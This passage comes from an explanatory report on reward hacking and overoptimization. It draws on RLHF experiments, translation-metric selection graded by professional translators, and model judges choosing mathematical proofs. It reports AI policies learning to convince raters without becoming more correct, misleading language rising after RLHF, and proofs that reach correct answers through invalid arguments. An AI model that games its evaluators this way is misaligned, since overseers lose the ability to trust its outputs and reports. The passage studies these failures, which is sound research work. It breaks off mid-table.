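In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for true correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed proxies. But the study compared only two points, before and after training, so it does not trace a curve. It also did not vary the raters' skill or time, and a domain expert with three minutes might have made many of the same mistakes.

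### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The training program cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the passage at all. So the policy could rarely find the right answer, and the proxy could reward only an argument that sounded right.

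They reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. The cuts therefore explain why the policy learned so little, but some other difference between the setups must explain the original decline in accuracy.

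The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task. They did not rerun that training, the version with the task-specific reward model, or any human evaluations.

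A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard practice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and the effect sizes probably do not carry over to well-built training. But raters did approve more of the output even though it had not become more correct, regardless of why the policy failed to improve. An experiment that used those raters as its gold standard would have appeared to show progress.

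*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but on a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common. On questions of political neutrality, the increases ranged from 4.1% for paltering (misleading people with true statements) to 9.8% for weasel words. These figures do not measure how often raters believed the misleading language.

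## Translations chosen by quality metrics and graded by human raters

Machine translation researchers often optimize outputs against learned metrics and then pay professional translators to grade the results. Someone who reads only English can tell whether a translation from German is fluent, but a translator can also notice when it reverses the meaning of the original.

### Metrics as reward models

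A learned translation metric is a neural network that predicts the grade a person would give a translation. It serves the same purpose as a reward model but is usually trained differently. The reward models in the earlier experiments learned from choices between pairs, whereas BLEURT, a widely used metric, learns directly from numerical grades given in the yearly evaluations at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation.

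Quality-estimation metrics score a translation using only the source text and the translation itself, just as a reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer. Reranking with such a metric is plain best-of-n, with a translation model as the policy and the metric as the proxy.

BLEURT and other reference-based metrics also need a human translation for comparison, which new text doesn't have. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the policy's own samples instead:

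1. The policy writes n translations of the same sentence.
2. The metric scores each translation against every sample in the set, treating that sample as if a person had written it.
3. Each translation's scores are averaged.
4. The translation with the highest average wins.

Suppose the policy translates the French idiom *Il pleut des cordes*, literally "it rains ropes", four times. With invented metric scores, the calculation looks like this:

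| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: It is raining ropes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| B: It is pouring | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C: It is raining heavily | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| D: The ropes are wet | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

MBR returns C, which has the most in common with the other samples, and D comes last because nothing else resembles it. The method relies on most of the policy's samples being sensible. If the policy had written the literal version A twice, A would average 0.66 and C 0.64, so MBR would return the mistake.

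MBR takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, n. With 1,000 samples, it needs a million metric scores per sentence, while quality-estimation reranking needs 1,000. The usual KL formula for best-of-n doesn't apply exactly to MBR, since a translation's average score depends on which other samples the policy draws. But a rule that keeps one of n samples can make any translation at most n times as probable as it was under the policy. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed ln n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 4.9 for 128.

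Translation studies usually compare the translation a metric selects with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word fragment at each step, or beam search, which tracks several partial translations and returns one with close to the highest probability. Both usually produce better translations than a random sample, which is where an overoptimization curve starts. A selection method can therefore improve on a random sample and still lose to greedy decoding. In that case the extra computation was wasted, but the loss doesn't prove that quality had peaked and started to fall.

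### How raters count errors

The main grading scheme in this research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater reads the source and the translation, marks each error, and records its category and severity. A mistranslation is an accuracy error, for example, and an awkward phrase is a style error. Each segment, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, gets a score from 0 for a flawless translation to 25 for the worst. A major error adds 5 points and a minor error adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1.

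A translation with one major mistranslation, one slightly awkward phrase and one misplaced comma scores 6.1. Lower is better, and an average of 1 equals one minor error per segment. Researchers can also see from the marks which kinds of error a selection method removes.

### Gains that professional translators confirmed

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested MBR with five metrics. Their policy had 375 million parameters and wrote 1,000 samples for each sentence of a news test set. Nine professional translators graded the results with MQM, four for English to German and five for German to English. These are the English-to-German results:

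| Translation | Score on the metric used for selection, beam search → MBR | Translators' MQM score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.2 → 34.8 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 62.5 → 64.1 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 85.3 → 86.0 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 26.8 → 50.0 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 71.6 → 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | – | 0.388 |

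BLEU and chrF count overlapping words or characters. YiSi compares word meanings using a neural network that was not trained on human grades. Selecting translations with any of the five metrics improved the score on that metric, but the translators rated the chrF and YiSi selections worse than beam search, and only the two BLEURT selections significantly better. Selecting with BLEURT version 0.2 reduced major errors of inappropriate terminology from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7.

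BLEURT helped because it can give a high score to a correct translation with unusual wording. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German report that an outbreak had come *mit Ansage*, meaning people could have seen it coming. Beam search returned "with announcement", which is literal and wrong. A human translator wrote "predictably", but the policy gave that sentence a probability about four million times lower than the beam search output.

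Even in this successful case, BLEURT greatly overstated the improvement. Version 0.2 scored the beam search output at 71.6, a human translation at 75.6 and the MBR output at 79.0, which put MBR above the human translation. The professional translators also graded MBR above beam search, but by their grades it closed only 22% of the gap between beam search and the human translation.

Quality-estimation reranking did worse. Three professional translators graded the English-to-German outputs from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). The two versions of COMET-QE in the table are quality-estimation metrics that had performed well in recent WMT tests.

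| Translation | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEURT 0.2 | Translators' grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

Each COMET-QE version scored the translations selected by the other above beam search output, but the translators graded both sets below it. A developer who optimized one version and checked the result with the other would therefore have reported an improvement. BLEURT, like the translators, scored both sets below beam search output, but it ranked the two sets in the opposite order.

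Freitag and colleagues found that some reranked outputs had crucial errors and some were unrelated to the source. They suspect this happened because the sample pool contained some very bad translations. If a metric badly overrates one translation in a thousand, a pool of 10 samples has a 1% chance of containing one, but a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. MBR gives some protection against unrelated translations because they usually differ from the rest of the pool, as "The ropes are wet" did in the invented example.

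### Many metrics and a stronger policy

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the test with a much stronger policy. They drew 128 samples per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and compared ways of choosing among them. Each of the six language pairs had 11 or 15 systems, including greedy decoding and selection by single metrics or by ensembles of metrics. Raters graded 400 segments per language pair, for a total of between 26,400 and 36,000 translations.

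One rater graded all the versions of a given segment, so a strict rater lowered every version's score equally and comparisons between systems remained fair. But no other rater's grades could offset that rater's dislike of a certain phrasing. Neither the main text of the paper nor the web page where Kovacs and colleagues released the ratings states the raters' qualifications. The study is therefore strong evidence from human raters who applied a professional scheme, but unlike the 2021 study, it can't count as a test by professional translators.

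MetricX is a learned metric that predicts MQM scores, so its scale also runs from 0 to 25 and lower is better. Selecting translations by MetricX lowered their MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.656. If that score were accurate, the selection would have removed almost one minor error per segment, or 58% of all error points. The human grades showed no such gain. Raters did not generally grade translations selected by a single metric better than those from greedy decoding, and in some cases graded them significantly worse.

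A study can also find no gain because it was too small to detect one. If the difference between two systems' grades for the same segment has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average difference over 400 segments has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. That is small enough to detect the 0.92-point improvement that MetricX predicted, but the study could easily miss a real improvement of 0.2 points. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that MetricX overestimated the gain than that selection had no benefit.

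### Why a second metric also overestimates the gain

Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another doesn't solve the problem. Compared with human grades, neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations even when a different neural metric had chosen them.

Learned metrics are likely to share errors because they are typically trained on the same WMT grades and start from similar pretrained language models. Suppose quality and the errors of two metrics are normally distributed with equal variance, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. A 2-point gain on the first metric then corresponds to a 1-point gain in real quality, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis of random error, but a 1.5-point gain on the second metric. The second metric's gain is closer to the real one but still 50% too large.

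Ensembles of metrics reduce the problem. For instance, the developer can rank the candidates by each metric and choose the one with the best average rank. A translation that one metric badly overrates will then lose unless the others overrate it too. In the human evaluations by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR with an ensemble outperformed MBR with a single metric.

The benefit depends on how much the metrics' errors overlap. If m metrics have equally large errors and any two errors have correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by

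ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With five metrics, the variance falls to 20% of the original if the errors are independent, but only to 60% if their correlation is 0.5. In the normal case above, the real share of the measured gain would rise from 50% with one metric to 83% with five if their errors are independent, or to 63% if they are correlated. A sixth metric from the same family would help little, but one trained differently could help more, even if it were somewhat less accurate by itself.

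Among the selected candidates, the metrics correlated only weakly with the raters' grades, partly because of the selection itself. In the normal case with equal variances, a metric's correlation with quality is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.39 across the winners of best-of-128, because the winners all have high scores that vary little. A low correlation after selection therefore doesn't prove that the metric was poor to begin with, though it does mean that the metric is a poor guide to the remaining differences, which are the ones that matter to a developer who wants to select harder.

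Noise in the human grades lowers the correlation further. If two raters' grades of the same segments have a correlation of 0.25, even a metric that measured true quality perfectly could reach a correlation of only 0.5 with either rater. This limit is the square root of the correlation between the raters, provided their errors are independent and equally large. It matters more here because each segment has only one rater.

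### Did better translations leave less to gain?

The two studies seem to conflict, since selecting translations with BLEURT brought a clear gain in 2021 and selecting them with a single metric generally brought none in 2024. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that Gemini's translations were already so good that selection could improve them less.

The 2021 results allow a partial test of the explanation, because the same method was used on two language pairs of very different difficulty. The translators gave beam search an error score of 2.030 for English to German but only 0.345 for German to English. MBR with BLEURT 0.2 lowered the first score by 0.369 points and the second by 0.073. The proportional reductions were similar, at 18% and 21%, but only the larger absolute gain was statistically significant. This fits the explanation. If a strong policy's translations averaged one error point per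 segment, a 20% reduction would be 0.2 points, which might not be detectable in a study with 400 segments.

Another 2021 experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Freitag and colleagues repeated MBR with a weaker policy of 93 million parameters, which had more room for improvement. The translators' grade on the 0-to-6 scale fell from 4.31 for beam search to 3.55 for MBR, although the BLEURT score improved slightly. With the larger policy, the grade had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. A better policy therefore made selection more useful in this range, probably because its samples were better both as candidates and as substitutes for human translations.

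The BLEURT score rose from 70.5 to 76.2 when the larger policy replaced the weaker one as the source of candidates only, and to 73.0 when it supplied only the stand-in references. This suggests that poor candidates do more harm than poor references, although BLEURT was the metric being optimized and no human raters graded these translations.

Both effects could operate at once. Selection may fail with a weak policy because the samples are bad, help with a moderately good one, and achieve little with an excellent one because few errors remain. But a lack of remaining errors can't explain why some selections were significantly worse than greedy decoding. A flawed metric could do no harm if the candidates were all equally good, so the pool must have included translations worse than the greedy one, and the metric must have chosen too many of them. The ensembles' success also shows that the 128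 candidates included better translations than the ones the single metrics picked.

The 2021 experiment also used BLEURT, 1,000 samples and a beam search baseline, while the later one used other metrics, 128 samples and a greedy decoding baseline. Separating the effects of these differences would require the same raters to grade several policies that use the same metrics.

Neither study traced an overoptimization curve with human grades. Freitag and colleagues varied the number of samples, and MBR scored higher than beam search on BLEURT with as few as 8 samples for English to German and 13 for German to English. The BLEURT scores also suggested that quality would keep improving beyond 1,000 samples. But professional translators graded MBR translations only when they were chosen from all 1,000 samples, so the translators might have preferred those chosen from 50.

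### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT provides newer evidence because it ranks competing translation systems first with automatic metrics and later with human raters. In August 2025 the organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic scores might favor systems that rerank with quality estimation or MBR. The human ranking would replace the automatic one.

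The warning proved justified, although the most striking case does not seem to have involved reranking. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. With 7 billion parameters, it still led the category for open models of up to 20 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs.

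The summary of Shy-hunyuan-MT lists fine-tuning and preference training but neither MBR nor quality estimation. Training can exploit a metric, just as reranking can. Kocmi and colleagues report that some teams used GEMBA-ESA, one of the ranking's own metrics, directly as a reward model. GEMBA-ESA is a model judge that grades translations without a human reference. The organizers had included it partly to reduce the bias toward reranked systems, and they ran it with two different language models. They don't name the teams in that passage, so it doesn't establish whether Shy-hunyuan-MT was one of them.

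The automatic ranking was itself an ensemble that, for most languages, averaged five scores, two from the model judges and three from learned metrics. When Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups by each score, the highest and lowest placements for the same translation were at least four groups apart in 56% of cases. Averaging such different scores should cancel some errors, but the resulting ranking still overstated a system's position across almost every language pair, so an ensemble that improves selection can still be unreliable for final evaluation.

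The metrics also helped determine which systems people graded. Grading every system by hand was too expensive, so the organizers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair. They took the eight best smaller open systems first, then filled the remaining places with the next best systems of any kind. Raters could correct an inflated score for a system on the list, but they never graded good systems that the metrics had scored too low to be included.

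Systems that relied heavily on metrics to rerank their translations could still do well with human raters. Eleven teams reported using MBR and nine used quality estimation separately. Algharb, which used both, ranked first by human grades for English to Chinese. Wenyiil, which combined both with an ensemble and automatic editing, ranked between first and third by human grades for English to Ukrainian. These were each system's best results, and both systems also had extensive training, so the rankings don't show how much reranking contributed.

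Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) reported a more direct success at the same conference. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, they trained a translation model to favor outputs that a quality-estimation model scored highly, and human evaluation confirmed an improvement. Training with a learned metric can evidently still improve translations, so the practical difficulty is knowing when higher scores stop reflecting better translations.

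The human raters at WMT were not all experts either. Professional translators or linguists graded English to Chinese, and professional translators graded English to Korean, where Shy-hunyuan-MT got its best human ranking, between first and third. A paid crowd of bilingual speakers graded English to Ukrainian, and the raters for Czech included researchers and students. For most pairs, raters marked errors and then gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 100.

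Professional raters can still disagree. The correlation between raters was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.64 for English to Ukrainian. The comparison is rough because the Chinese task had 39 raters and the Ukrainian task only two, and the texts and systems also differed. Low agreement makes individual grades noisy, but averaging over hundreds of segments can still distinguish systems if the differences are large enough.

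Raters who mark errors can also miss what makes a translation good. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, even though they are not obviously easy to translate. One possible reason is that the literary texts, unlike those in other fields, were not filtered for difficulty. Another, suggested by Kocmi and colleagues, is that raters looking for errors may give high scores to translations that contain no mistakes but fail to capture the author's voice. A policy optimized for such grades could learn to write safe, correct but lifeless prose and still receive high scores from experts.

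## Mathematical proofs chosen by a model judge and graded by competition mathematicians

A proof has a clearer standard of quality than a translation, because it either establishes its claim or doesn't. Software can check a final answer against the known one, but a correct answer can come from an invalid argument. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read the arguments behind models' correct answers to contest problems. When the argument also had to be valid, accuracy fell by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. They also tested how well a model judge can pick a valid proof out of several attempts.

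### Thirteen graders and 5,062 proofs

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems. Most of the problems come from high-school contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Thirteen people graded the proofs over four weeks. Each had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for a national team, which makes them domain experts whose experience closely matches the task. The researchers contacted them personally to check that they were qualified and motivated. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that ran the project with ETH Zurich, describes the outside contributors as Bulgarian competitors and national team coaches.

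Graders marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave written reasons. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in ordinary contest marking, so a proof with a small calculation error or an easily fixed missing case could still pass. A proof failed if it left out heavy algebra, called a difficult step trivial, generalized from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search could not find. Graders could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. They accepted 43% of the corpus.

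Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist when it seemed to be stuck, often on problems unrelated to geometry.

After several hundred proofs had been graded, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving the graders a short summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, that listed possible flaws but gave no verdict. Graders said this made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers also checked whether the summaries biased the graders toward o4-mini's own verdicts, and found no significant change in how often the graders agreed with them.

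They nevertheless withheld the summaries in the best-of-n experiment because o4-mini was also the proxy there. If o4-mini missed a flaw when it selected a proof, its summary would probably miss the same flaw, and a grader who relied on the summary might miss it too and score the proof too highly. The graders therefore worked without an aid they had found useful.

### Four ways to choose one proof from eight

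In this experiment, o4-mini was both the policy and the proxy. It wrote eight proofs for each problem, and Dekoninck and colleagues had it choose one by each of four methods.

| Method | Procedure | Judgments for eight proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no scoring | Judge each proof correct or incorrect, then take any proof judged correct | 8 |
| Point scoring | Grade each proof from 0 to 7, then take the highest grade | 8 |
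| Knockout ranking | Compare proofs in pairs and drop the loser until one is left | 7 |
| Round-robin ranking | Compare every proof with every other, fit a Bradley–Terry rating to the results, then take the highest rating | 28 |

A single proof by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time. Having the judge choose a proof by scoring raised this to 36%, and by ranking to 47%. On the 60 problems for which people had graded all eight proofs, the ranking methods beat the scoring methods by about 10 points. Round-robin beat knockout by 3 points on these problems, but that is a difference of about two problems, so the evidence that round-robin is better is weak. On a larger set of over 130 problems, round-robin ranking improved on a single proof by 17 points, so the 21-point rise from 26% to 47% probably comes from the 60 problems.

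A hypothetical example shows how knockout and round-robin rankings differ. Suppose one of the eight proofs is correct, and the model judge picks it over a wrong proof 80% of the time. The correct proof must win three comparisons in a row to win a knockout, which happens 51% of the time. A random pick would be correct 12.5% of the time. In a round-robin, the correct proof wins 5.6 of its seven comparisons on average and each wrong proof wins about 3.2, so the correct proof can lose once or twice and still finish first.

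Ranking did better than scoring, probably because direct comparison forces a choice between two proofs that would both get full marks when graded separately. More computation can't fully explain the difference, because knockout ranking used one judgment fewer than either scoring method.

### The shortfall is not overoptimization

No selection method can succeed on a problem if all eight proofs are wrong. The ceiling is therefore pass@n, the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the eight. Dekoninck and colleagues plot this ceiling beside their selection curves but don't state its value in the text. The ceiling must be at least as high as the best selection result.

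In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used 29 problems, each with 16 proofs written by o3 and graded by experts from 0 to 7. When a simple yes-or-no judge chose one proof per problem, the average expert grade was 2.48. Their own model judge, ProofGrader, reached 4.14, and always choosing the proof with the highest expert grade would have given 4.62. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple judge and the best possible average. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof graded 6 or higher, so with a pass mark of 6, no judge could have chosen a passing proof for more than 14 problems (48%).

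Falling short of the ceiling means that the proxy did not select the best proof available. The chosen proofs can still improve as n grows, and Dekoninck and colleagues report no decline. Both scoring methods leveled off after five proofs, while both ranking methods were still improving at eight.

Yes-or-no scoring should produce a plateau. Suppose the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, and the model judge accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Then 20% of all proofs are correct and accepted, and 15% are wrong and accepted. An accepted proof is therefore correct only 57% of the time (20 out of 35), however many proofs the policy writes. If the judge accepts none, the developer picks one at random.

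| Proofs written | Chosen proof is correct | Pool contains a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 5 | 51% | 76% |
| 8 | 56% | 90% |
| 100 | 57% | 100% |

The shortfall grows from zero to 43 points even though quality never falls. With fixed error rates like these, yes-or-no scoring cannot cause overoptimization on any problem where the judge accepts correct proofs more often than wrong ones. Point scoring and ranking lack this guarantee because they select the proof the judge rates highest, which in a large enough pool could be an unusually persuasive wrong one.

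Eight proofs are too few to test for this. Picking the highest-scoring of eight proofs gives a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 nats, and no rule for picking one of eight can exceed 2.1 nats. Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n run reached about 10 nats.

### What 90.4% agreement implies

Two people graded about a tenth of the corpus independently and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs with probability p, and the errors are independent, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

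0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, and the smaller solution is p = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 5.1%. The agreement rate has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so p is between 3.6% and 6.5%.

Assuming that graders err independently is generous to them, because the resulting error rate of 5% is close to the lowest the data allow. When two graders disagree about whether a proof is correct, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreements on 9.6% of proofs imply an average error rate of at least 4.8%, even if the graders never make the same mistake. The independence assumption adds only a quarter of a percentage point for shared mistakes.

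Graders are likely to share mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when a grader overlooked an error in the proof, and an error that one olympiad competitor misses is more likely than average to be missed by another. Suppose 4% of all proofs contain a flaw that every grader misses, and each grader independently misjudges 5.3% of the rest. Agreement would still be 90.4%, but each grader would be wrong about 9% of the time.

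Selection could make the problem worse, as it could with the summarization labelers. If the proxy misses the same flaws as the graders, the measured success rate could keep rising after the true rate stops. The 90.4% figure also covers the whole corpus. Graders may have made errors more often in the best-of-n experiment, where they worked without summaries and many of the problems came from the difficult IMO Shortlist.

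The same arithmetic gives a rough error rate for the proxy, o4-mini, which matched the human verdict 83.8% of the time in a test on 293 proofs. A perfect judge would match about 95%, because some human verdicts are wrong. If all errors are independent, o4-mini misjudges about 12% of proofs. The best-of-n experiment depended entirely on its judgment of its own proofs, where it matched the human verdict 81.3% of the time. That was lower than its rate for any of the three other models in the comparison, although the margins of error are nearly five points. GPT-5, the best judge in the test, matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time when the majority of its five verdicts was used, about as often as one person matched another.

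### Testing new judges without new grading

Competition mathematicians graded eight proofs for each of the 60 problems, giving 480 verdicts. Any new selection method must choose one of the eight proofs for each problem, so a researcher can look up whether the choice was correct. The same verdicts can be used to test selection at every smaller n. For example, there are 56 ways to draw five proofs from eight, and averaging over all of them gives a steadier estimate than a single draw.

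This works only if experts have graded every sample, which multiplies their work by n. For the rest of the larger set, people graded only some of the eight proofs, so a new method could choose one that nobody had graded. Dekoninck and colleagues report no result for knockout ranking on that set.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) reused the 60-problem and 29-problem pools, on which earlier results had conflicted. Ranking had done better than scoring on the 60 problems, but Ma and colleagues had found that scoring on a 7-point scale did better on the 29. To find out why, Mahdavi and colleagues tested two newer open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, with round-robin ranking, yes-or-no scoring and 7-point scoring. They repeated each test eight times because the results varied widely.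 On the 60 problems alone, this required at least 2,880 choices but no new expert grading.

They found that the best method depended on the model and the pool. Unlike in the 2025 experiment, they scored each proof by averaging 32 judgments, which makes the scores less noisy and breaks many ties. Further judgments brought no improvement. The advantage of ranking in the original experiment may therefore be specific to o4-mini or to scores based on few judgments.

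Averaging different model judges generally did no better than using the best one alone, unlike the ensembles of translation metrics that Kovacs and colleagues tested. Giving the judge a reference proof or a marking scheme did not improve selection either. Each problem in the smaller pool changes the success rate by 3.4 points, so results on that pool can show only large differences.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried much stronger selection on one USAMO problem that GPT-OSS-120B could barely solve. The model wrote 256 proofs, a knockout reduced them to 16, and the one with the highest average over 32 scores was selected. This method chose a correct proof half the time, while the baseline without the extra selection never did. The result is encouraging, but one problem is not enough to tell whether quality would peak at some n below 256.

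The pool contains only o4-mini's proofs, so researchers who reuse it cannot learn how training against the judge would change a policy. Mistaken verdicts also remain in the pool, and a new judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct. If researchers test many judges on the same 60 problems and report the best, part of that judge's lead will be due to luck.

### Shortcuts in the graded data

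The corpus can also be used to train a model judge, but the judge could learn misleading patterns in the labels. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". This rule matched human verdicts 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It works because the models are bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with hyphens. A policy optimized against a judge that had learned this rule would be rewarded for adding hyphens.

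They then trained an open model on the corpus with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the human verdicts. On a harder set of contest proofs, the share of proofs it accepted that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognize badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications, and had improved little at checking the mathematics. Such a judge would be a good proxy only until the policy learned to write neat proofs.

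### Lenient model graders in 2026

Model judges make their most damaging errors on hard problems, where correct proofs are rare. In a test by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs that all had critical errors. Neither a majority vote over five judgments nor a reference solution fixed this. Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and 15% of flawed ones. If half of the proofs are correct, 87% of the accepted ones will be correct, but if only one in 20 is correct, the figure drops to 26%.

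*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how leniently model judges grade proofs, using 272 university-level problems. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Whenever possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts on average, DeepSeek-V3 up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36.

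Because scores are capped at 1, a lenient judge can overrate only flawed proofs, which brings their scores closer to those of good ones. This can change which proof best-of-n selects, whereas adding the same amount to every score would not. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs and the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed.

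In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 solutions by taking reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planting errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. Two human graders agreed exactly on 58% of the solutions and within one point on 85%. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more heavily, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that well. Planted errors in otherwise polished proofs may resemble the errors that remain after strong selection, but people chose these errors, and a policy under optimization might make different ones.

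The same study offers a partial remedy. A model argues for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair those arguments are, spending more effort on the promising grades. Compared with ProofGrader, this method improved weighted kappa by 26.4% and reduced grading error by 14%.

According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best inexpensive open models match frontier models in pass-or-fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every vote is positive makes accepted proofs more reliable but misses more correct ones than a majority vote does. A developer who wants to avoid persuasive wrong proofs would therefore prefer unanimity, though it helps less when the votes tend to miss the same errors, as GPT-5's apparently did.

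Several of the judges in QEDBench now have successors, which may be better graders. Better mathematical ability wouldn't be enough to show this, because Gonzalez and colleagues found that skill at solving problems does not guarantee reliable grading. Vals AI's *ProofBench*, which is unrelated to the expert-graded pool of Ma and colleagues, avoids unreliable grading by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. A high score shows that a model can write valid formal proofs, but not that it can find hidden flaws in proofs written in ordinary language.

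## Prose chosen by a writing reward model and judged by professional writers

Prose can't be formally checked the way a proof can, and even skilled readers can disagree about which of two paragraphs is better. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on edits by expert writers and used it to choose among revisions of machine-written drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked the results, so people with similar training supplied both the reward model's training data and the gold standard.

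### A reward model built from edits

The training data came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers edited. The paragraphs are fiction and non-fiction, run from 150 to 400 words, and received about eight edits each. The edited version counts as better than the draft, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. In one example, editing raised the score from 3.3 to 7.0. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of drafts and edited versions for training, 67 for tuning and 215 for testing.

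They preferred edits to ordinary comparisons because two separately written answers can differ in many ways and both be bad. An edit keeps most of the content and changes what the expert disliked.

Each pair gave four training examples. In two, the model had to pick the better paragraph, with the order swapped between them. In the other two, it had to score a single paragraph. The most accurate model was trained on both kinds. It was based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and it beat versions based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its scores approximate grades on a fixed scale, so they have some meaning by themselves, unlike Bradley–Terry scores.

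### What 74% accuracy includes

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the model on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The table shows how often the model and three other systems picked the better text. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-generated text, so they treated the text it rated as more human-looking as its choice.

| Source | Texts compared | Writing reward model | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram |
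|---|---|---|---|---|---|
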